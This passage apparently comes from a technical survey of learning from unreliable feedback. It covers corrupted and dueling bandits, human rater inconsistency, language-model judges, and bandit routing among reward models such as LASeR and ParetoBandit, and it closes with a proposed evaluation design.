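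Bar-On and Mansour (2024), in *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations*, derive a bound of order $\sqrt{KT}+C$ without requiring fixed average rewards. Each wrong report can make the learner's choice look better than it is and the best option look worse, so the true regret exceeds the observed regret by at most $2C$. This argument works just as well when the benchmark changes over time:

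$$\text{dynamic latent regret}\;\le\;\text{dynamic observed regret}+2C$$

Here $C$ is the sum over rounds of the largest bias in each round. When $C$ is small, the inequality guarantees that low observed regret means low latent regret, so tracking the reports is safe.

The flattering judge doesn't qualify. Suppose it is the only source, and a mistaken user asks about politics in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. The judge's largest bias on these cases is 0.6, so $C=600$ and the inequality allows a loss of 1,200. Always agreeing would produce a loss of 500, and the loss over 1,000 rounds can't exceed 1,000 anyway. The budget therefore confines the damage to the affected cases but doesn't limit it within them.

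Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, consider people whose judgments improve with practice. The size of their errors shrinks as $t^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, so for $\rho$ above zero the total error grows as $T^\rho$. They prove that regret must be at least of order $\max\{\sqrt T,T^\rho\}$, and their algorithm nearly achieves this bound. If $\rho$ is at most one half, the raters' early mistakes don't worsen the rate at which regret grows. With $\rho=0.8$, total error over 10,000 rounds is about 2,000, and the $T^\rho$ term sets the bound. The guarantee assumes that errors shrink over time, so it doesn't cover raters who tire.

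### Reports that the learner can revise later

A fast score may stand in for a better one that arrives later. In Bar-On and Mansour's example, an online advertisement's estimated value rises when the user clicks, rises again if the user buys something, and falls if the user leaves. An assistant's developer might similarly use a judge's score until a human review is ready.

In their model, every round can change the recorded loss of any earlier round. When all options' losses are visible, their algorithm adds up the latest version of every past loss and gives each option a weight of $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is its total. Hedge would have kept the original losses in its weights. The regret bound is

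$$\sqrt{4\ln K\left(\frac T2+2D\right)}$$

where $D$ adds up, over all rounds, the largest error in any option's current total. The proof compares the learner's weights with those it would have used had it known the true totals. An error of $e$ in the totals adds at most $2\eta e$ to the loss in that round.

Suppose there are five options and each true loss arrives after 100 rounds. Before then, the learner has either a provisional score or nothing. The table gives the bound for 10,000 rounds.

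| Provisional scores | Typical error in a total | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 180 |
| Off by 0.2 in random directions | About 2 | 540 |
| Off by 0.2 in the same direction | 20 | 1,610 |
| None | Up to 100 | 3,590 |

Using even a biased provisional score can be much better than waiting, if the correction always comes. Random errors do less harm than bias because they partly cancel within each total.

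The guarantee is much weaker when the learner sees losses only for the option it chose. The bound then has order $\sqrt{KT+\Lambda}$ up to logarithms, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the sizes of the errors, so errors don't cancel. The theorem also requires $T\ge256Kd^4$, where $d$ is the longest time a report can stay wrong. With five options, 10,000 rounds allow a delay of only one round, and a delay of 100 would require 128 billion rounds. For longer delays, the learner can stop accepting corrections after a cutoff, but any remaining error then counts towards regret as corruption does.

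The reports change in this model, but the regret is static. The model is better suited to a fixed best source with slow audits than to a source that deteriorates.

### Comparisons by biased evaluators

Human raters often compare two answers instead of scoring one. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one the evaluator prefers.

The best option can be defined as a Condorcet winner, which is at least as likely to win as to lose against every other option, or as a Borda winner, which has the highest chance of beating an option chosen at random. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) studies both when preferences change. With $K$ options and $S$ stretches of equal length over $T$ rounds, the best regret rate is $\sqrt{KST}$ for Condorcet winners and $(KS)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for Borda winners. For five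 options and five stretches in 10,000 rounds, these formulas give 500 and about 1,360. Regret is higher for Borda winners because the learner has to keep comparing options with rivals it already knows are bad.

Their algorithm reaches the Borda rate without knowing how many changes will occur, and that rate depends only on the number of significant changes. For Condorcet winners, their earlier work showed that no algorithm can reach $\sqrt{KST}$, where $S$ is the number of significant changes, unless preferences follow a consistent ranking. Human preferences may not follow one, since people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

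These results still use the evaluator's preference as the standard of quality. *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* (Tang, Zhou and Huang, 2025) measures regret against the ground truth instead. A learner that knows the evaluators' bias can correct for it, and can then also learn from evaluators who reliably oppose the truth.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose an evaluator reverses the correct preference with a known probability $f$. If a better answer should win with probability $q$, it wins with probability $\tilde q=(1-f)q+f(1-q)$, so

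$$q=\frac{\tilde q-f}{1-2f}$$

An evaluator who reverses 90% of preferences is as informative as one who reverses 10%. At a 45% reversal rate, correcting for the reversals makes the sampling error ten times as large as with an evaluator who never reverses, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. At 50%, the comparisons carry no information.

An unknown bias is harder to handle because comparisons alone can't separate it from quality. An answer that wins 74% of its comparisons may be the better one, with $q=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, or the worse one, with $q=0.2$ and $f=0.9$. Tang and colleagues estimate quality and bias together and prove regret of the same order as with known bias, but with a bounded error. If such an error affected every round, its total would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

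Some assumptions about the form of the bias can let a learner separate it from true quality. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) assumes that each option belongs to one of two known groups, that the evaluator's bias is a fixed amount that depends only on the group, and that true quality is a linear function of the option's features. If a judge gave the same bonus to every answer that agrees with the user, a regression could separate that bonus from quality, as long as the answers varied enough in their other features. Once only a few similar answers could still be the best, the learner may have to try answers it knows are worse to measure the bonus. If the learner doesn't correct for the bias, its regret can grow linearly.

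*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2025) adds context to a model in which an adversary reverses some preferences. When fitting the model, its algorithm weights each comparison according to the learner's uncertainty.

### Which assumptions each guarantee covers

The table treats sources as the options wherever the theorem allows it. "Partial feedback" means that the learner receives feedback only from the sources it queries. A yes under "strategic sources" means that honest reporting is a source's best strategy. No row has a yes in every column.

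Wei and Luo's method covers drift, context and partial feedback, but it needs a true loss in every round. Random audits could probably replace some of those losses, with a penalty like the one derived above. Strategic sources are harder to handle. If a source reports honestly until its weight is high and then turns dishonest, the number of switches depends on the learner's decisions, so a limit on $S$ that holds for one learner may fail for another.

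| Result | Drift | Context | Partial feedback | Rare audits are enough | Strategic sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Besbes and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wei and Luo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suk and Agarwal, for comparisons | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Derivation with audits at rate $p$ | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Label-efficient prediction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
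| CESA-LinUCB (the proof has a gap) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hao and Duan, one worker per round (the bound fails in long runs) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bar-On and Mansour | In the reports only | No | Yes | No | No |

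## Evidence from human raters and language-model judges

The dynamic guarantees depend on how often reliability changes and by how much. Measuring these changes requires trusted answers, which many rating datasets lack. Without them, researchers can still measure consistency, meaning whether a rater gives the same item the same score twice.

### Rating the same thing twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets of human ratings for inconsistency. In one of them, PRISM, people scored answers from AI systems, and some scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs. An appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity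 threshold, but from 43,933 pairs. The lower figure is safer because the larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which a consistent rater would score differently.

Forty-four exactly identical pairs still differed by 15 points or more, with an average difference of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as involving content that gives people little to prefer, such as greetings, where noise does a learner little harm. They classified another 14 as involving questions such as whether a celebrity is a good role model, where one person can weigh the same considerations differently on different days.

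The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri's team compared prompts that made the same request in different words.

| Request | People who rated both | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average score for each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 100 | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
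| Finding flaws in software | 90 | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 91 | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The last two requests produced similar numbers of large differences, but these differences would affect a learner in different ways. On the software request, they nearly cancelled out, as noise does. On the reactor request, the average fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, and adding raters would not remove that shift. The wording may have biased the raters, or they may have seen a real difference, since only one version mentions ignoring alarms.

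### Where the 18.6% comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, they split the *PluriHarms* raters at the median of an inconsistency measure and dropped the more inconsistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

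Compared with drawing votes from all raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 17 flips are 11.3% of the 150 prompts. Counting all 28 gives 18.7%, which is close to the reported figure but includes flips caused by removing the more consistent raters. Ghafouri's team don't give the denominator, so 11.3% is the safer reading unless they left some prompts out.

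They also write that filtering shifts the average rating by more than 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Removing one half shifts the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

Some labels would flip even if the removed raters were chosen at random. On a prompt that divides 100 people evenly, dropping a random half typically moves the share of "harmful" votes by about five percentage points. *PluriHarms* has many such prompts because 64% of its prompts were meant to fall near the middle of the scale. The simulation doesn't include a random half for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the 17 flips are due to inconsistency.

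### Why inconsistency is not error

The measure that divides the raters is calculated for each rater and each theme, such as privacy. It is the variance of the rater's scores on that theme divided by the variance expected for random sets of prompts that the same person rated. It doesn't use repeated items, and prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every privacy prompt, while another gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a named child's records. The second rater has the higher variance but is probably the better judge.

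This may partly explain why the consistent raters were also stricter (a rater's inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65). A learner that removed "inconsistent" raters could therefore make its labels stricter without making them more accurate.

Even a perfect measure of consistency would not be a measure of accuracy. If a rater answers yes-or-no questions wrongly with probability $e$, and the errors on two occasions are independent, the two answers differ with probability

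$$d=2e(1-e)$$

A rater who contradicts themselves 18% of the time could be right 90% of the time or only 10% of the time. A rater who makes the same mistake every time never contradicts themselves. When a question has a fixed right answer, inconsistent answers show that some are wrong, but not which ones.

Harm ratings may have no right answer. *PluriHarms* told raters to use their own values, and it treated disagreement as information about those values. It found that safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which would not happen if the differences between raters were only noise.

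In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, about half of the unexplained variation in inconsistency is between themes and only 11% is between raters. Raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen raters in advance. This is some evidence for tracking trust by topic, although themes may also differ in how varied their prompts are.

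### Fatigue

If raters change during a session, the damage depends on whether they change in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that stressful or tiring conditions shift preferences across many raters at once, and includes a plan for testing this.

Suppose rested raters prefer a careful answer over a quick one 70% of the time, and tired raters do so 40% of the time. If each group supplies half of the labels, the careful answer wins 55% of comparisons. In the usual model of preferences, the learned difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, so it falls from 0.85 with rested raters alone to 0.20 with the mixture. Collecting more labels from the same mixture only makes the estimate of 0.20 more precise. If three quarters of the labels came from tired raters, the reward model would favour the quick answer.

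*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that chose annotators for each item using their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The annotators were simulated, with moods that varied over the day and fatigue that lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. On five datasets with known labels, the system produced fewer annotation errors than one that ignored mood and fatigue, while the model trained on the labels improved less. Because the fatigue was simulated, the results show the value of knowing about it but not how much real raters tire.

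The Galaxy Zoo volunteers did change over time, but not necessarily because of fatigue.

### What agreement between judges shows

Language-model judges are easier to study because a researcher can give several of them the same answers. The measurements described earlier showed that one judge's position errors changed between releases, and that nine judges shared so many mistakes that they were worth about two independent judges. The relative accuracy of reward models also varies by topic. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) cite a labelled preference benchmark on which the top-ranked reward model beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but loses to it on factuality.

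*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) shows that judges can agree on averages and still disagree on individual cases. ParetoBandit is a router that sends each prompt to one of several language models, learns from a judge's scores, and keeps spending within a budget. To test whether the results depended on the judge, Taberner-Miller had three judges from different companies score the same answers from three models to 2,000 prompts. The judges do differ, but there is no trusted answer to compare them with.

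All three judges ranked the models in the same order on average: Gemini-2.5-Pro, then Mistral-Large, then Llama-3.1-8B. On individual prompts, the other two judges chose the same best model as DeepSeek-R1 only 51% and 48% of the time. Agreement was only slightly higher (56% and 58%) on prompts where DeepSeek-R1's scores for the models were at least 0.3 apart. The judges may have agreed on the worst model but not on the best.

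Taberner-Miller argues that these disagreements make little difference, because following DeepSeek-R1's choices earns at least 97.4% of the reward that each other judge's own choices would earn. But choosing at random would earn 92% to 94%, and always choosing Gemini does better than following another judge.

| Judge that scores the result | Own choice for each prompt | Always Gemini | Choices by the other two judges |
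|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.926 and 0.926 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.955 and 0.953 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.923 and 0.915 |

In all six comparisons, using one judge's scores to choose a model for each prompt gave worse results, as scored by another judge, than ignoring the prompt. Tied scores could explain part of this if the tie-breaking rule often picked a weaker model. Even so, the table gives no evidence that what a router learns about individual prompts from one judge also holds for another judge.

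Taberner-Miller also retrained the router under each judge, without a budget limit or prior knowledge. Over 1,328 test prompts, its observed regret was 52%, 54% and 61% lower than that of random choice, with the same judge supplying the rewards and measuring the regret. Based on the averages in the table, always choosing Gemini would have given a regret of about 41, 21 and 27, lower than the router's 51, 33 and 38. Most of the router's gain over random choice could therefore have come from learning to avoid the weakest model. However, always choosing Gemini would not keep to a budget, which is the router's main purpose.

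The three judges agree on the average ranking of these three models, so that ranking doesn't depend on which judge is used. It could still be wrong, since the judges may share a bias. Taberner-Miller leaves comparison with human preferences to future work.

### Choosing reward models during training

Bandit algorithms can also choose which source trains the model. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, used one to select among existing reward models. For each batch of prompts, training goes through four steps:

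1. A contextual bandit picks one reward model, based on the prompts and on how well each reward model has done before.
2. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them.
3. The language model trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, using DPO.
4. The bandit receives a reward that is higher when the training loss is lower.

Llama-3-8B trained with LASeR had an average accuracy on three reasoning datasets 1.45 percentage points higher than with the best single reward model and 2.67 points higher than with an ensemble that combined all the scores. Training took half as long as with the ensemble because only one reward model had to run at a time. On open-ended instructions, the LASeR-trained model won 56% of comparisons against the model trained with the best single reward model and 73% against the ensemble-trained model.

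The differences between the reward models were real, and the reasoning tests had known answers, but the bandit didn't use those answers. It favoured reward models whose preferences were easy to learn, so, like trust based on prediction errors, it can rank a consistently biased source above a truthful but noisy one. If a truthful reward model mislabels a random 20% of pairs, the average loss can't fall below 0.50 unless the language model memorises some of the labels, while the loss for a reward model that always prefers flattery can fall close to zero. The reasoning results suggest that low loss accompanied useful feedback in those tests, but they don't show that it would with a consistently biased source.

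Wu and Lu developed BayesianRouter, a successor to LASeR, to fix three weaknesses they saw in it. LASeR chose one reward model for a whole batch, could settle on a poor one too early, and started with no knowledge of the models' strengths. BayesianRouter first runs every reward model on a dataset of labelled preferences and trains a network to predict which will be right about a given pair of answers. The main part of the network learns only from pairs where one reward model was right and another wrong. A second part learns from all the pairs, since pairs where the models agree also give information about their accuracy.

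During training, the router starts from these predictions and updates them based on the language model's progress. For each pair of answers, it randomly draws a plausible value for every reward model, given its uncertainty, and uses the reward model with the highest value. Wu and Lu report that the router outperformed single reward models, ensembles and LASeR on tests of instruction-following and reasoning. Each pair needs only one reward-model call, although building the offline dataset requires running every reward model.

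Earlier knowledge can also mislead a learner. In ParetoBandit, starting with accurate information about the models reduced median regret from 78 to 56. When Taberner-Miller swapped the records of the best and worst models and gave them the same strong weight, regret rose to 107. Records from mathematics questions alone still helped, lowering regret to 61. ParetoBandit discounts old data by a constant factor, which limits the harm from misleading records.

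Forgetting does not guarantee a quick recovery, though. In another test, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral-Large's scores by about 18% for 608 prompts and then restored them. At a moderate budget, the router reduced that model's share of prompts from 71% to 50%, but the share had risen only to 54% by the end of the next 608 prompts. The simulated change affected the model's quality, not the judge's reliability, so the test measures how well the router follows reported rewards without checking whether they are true.

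The experiments on ESA and on Hao and Duan's rule trained agents or models, but used constructed feedback sources. Wang simulated drift. Wu replayed verdicts from 32 real judges but didn't train a model on them.

### An adequate test

A convincing test of online trust would follow real sources whose reliability changes for reasons the experimenters did not design, such as long shifts for human raters or a new model release for language-model judges. Each rating needs a timestamp, the identity of the rater or the exact version of the judge, and the case it refers to. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify raters and usually lack records of workload and breaks. Researchers would probably have to collect these data as the ratings come in.

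The test also needs trusted answers for a random sample of cases. These answers should come from something independent of the feedback sources, such as a hidden test or an expert with more time and information, and the sources should not know which cases are in the sample. Questions with checkable answers are the best starting point, because researchers can then measure error without first deciding whose values count.

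Detecting a fall in a rater's accuracy from 85% to 75% with 80% power takes about 250 audited reports from that rater before the change and 250 after it. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900 in each period. If 20 raters share the work and five rate each case, getting 250 audited reports per rater requires 1,000 trusted answers in each period. If all 20 rate every audited case, 250 trusted answers per period are enough.

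Repeated items are a cheaper addition. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, an estimated self-contradiction rate of 18% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a rater who answers at random, but not to detect a modest effect of fatigue.

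Experimenters should assign cases at random across each session to separate rater fatigue from changes in the work being rated. They can also have a language-model judge rescore a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. If scores on that set stay the same while the judge's accuracy on new answers falls, the trained model has probably started producing answers that the judge misjudges.

The most important baseline is an offline estimator, such as Dawid-Skene with accuracies that can change, refit every night on all reports and audits collected so far. It must not use later data to set earlier trust weights. A developer who keeps a log can run this easily, so an online method is worth using only if it does better. Other useful baselines are equal weights, the best single source from the early audits, and training on the audits alone.

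Experimenters can use a recorded log to compare how accurately these methods estimate trust, but not to determine which method produces the best assistant, because the log has no reports on answers the logged policy never gave. To compare the assistants, they need to train a separate copy of the same model with each method, collect live reports on each copy's answers, and give every method the same budget for reports and audits.

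Researchers should then score the finished models against trusted answers to new questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, it takes around 3,500 questions to detect a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which is about the size of LASeR's gain over the best single reward model. Each method also needs several training runs, because a difference between two individual models could come from chance in training.
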